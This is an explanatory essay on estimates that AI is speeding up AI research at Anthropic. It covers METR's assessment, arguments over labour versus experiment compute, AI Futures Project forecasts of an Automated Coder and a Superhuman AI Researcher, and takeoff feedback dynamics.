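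The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

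METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in AI progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

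Outsiders can't check all of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The benchmarks in the index are also getting too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in public models.

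Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

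Company revenue has accelerated too, but it is a poor test of AI acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the combined rate rises even if neither company grows any faster.

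### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra's argument begins with effective compute, which at recent rates doubles roughly 3.4 times a year, with about 1.85 doublings coming from larger training runs and about 1.6 from better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, raising the total to 6.9 doublings a year would require 5 from algorithms, about three times as many as before. Her own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

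Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms. If only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so finding them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams have to coordinate.

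Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. Their reports are weak support because people are bad at judging their own speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that only labour increased. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but chips for experiments are a separate input.

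Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the speed of software progress through labour alone would take 7.4 times as much labour. Tripling both labour and experiment compute would achieve the same speedup, with labour accounting for only 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. By Tadepalli's own calculation, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

If he is right, part of the acceleration depends on whether a company can keep buying or renting more chips, and the chip industry and the power grid limit how many it can add. The feedback from AI alone would then be weaker than METR's 80 percent figure suggests.

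### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In its forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, growth in effective compute similarly lets AI take over coding and then get better at choosing experiments. Both changes make effective compute grow faster.

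The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when the milestone would be reached, although nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026 the group added two methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding.

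A simplified version of the coding method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently made coders twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain was doubling every five months. The gain is the speed-up minus one, so that an AI that leaves coders at their normal speed has a gain of zero.

1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19.
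2. That takes log2(19), or 4.2, doublings.
3. At five months each, the wait is 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the present gain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speed-up was 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. Starting from that figure would require 8.9 doublings and delay the date to spring 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had expected. The August update changed little. It put real-world progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from the 65 percent estimate in Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026).

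METR's assessment changed the forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7.) That put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

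All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would go beyond human-level AI. They used several methods:

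| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming software feedback is strong enough | During 2027 |
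| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

These dates support one another less than they seem to, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, on METR's estimate or on both. The last method is also sensitive to its starting point. Keeping only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later.

When a measured result is one that a model gave a very low probability, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI's 80 percent share of that speed-up would alone make it about 1.24 times as fast. That would hardly have been a surprise, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.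 The November update acknowledges that it was written quickly and may contain modelling errors, but says these probably wouldn't change its main conclusions.

### Gradual, but not steady

METR estimates that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. That put it a year ahead of its old trend, and the gain came from a series of models. AI has sped up its own development, but it hasn't caused a leap by AI Impacts' ten-year standard.

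The same progress can look more abrupt to people outside the company. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the unreleased models shows a steady acceleration. If developers keep their best systems private for longer, outsiders will see larger jumps even when progress inside the company is smooth.

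The basic model has a threshold at r = 1, like the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, but crossing it makes little difference at first. If the first doubling takes six months, the first ten doublings take 5.9 years at r = 0.95 and 4.3 years at r = 1.05. A nuclear chain reaction can go through thousands of generations in a fraction of a second, whereas a new generation of AI currently takes months.

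The feedback loop therefore supports the claim that AI can reach human level without a leap. It undermines forecasts that assume a fixed doubling time, because the doubling time would change most in the years before human-level AI. A takeoff of a year or two would probably also count as fast by Christiano's output test.

People would also have less time to react as gradual progress continued. At r = 1.4, with a first doubling of six months, the first five doublings would take 21 months and the next five would take eight. A forecaster who extended the original pace would expect those next five to take 30 months.
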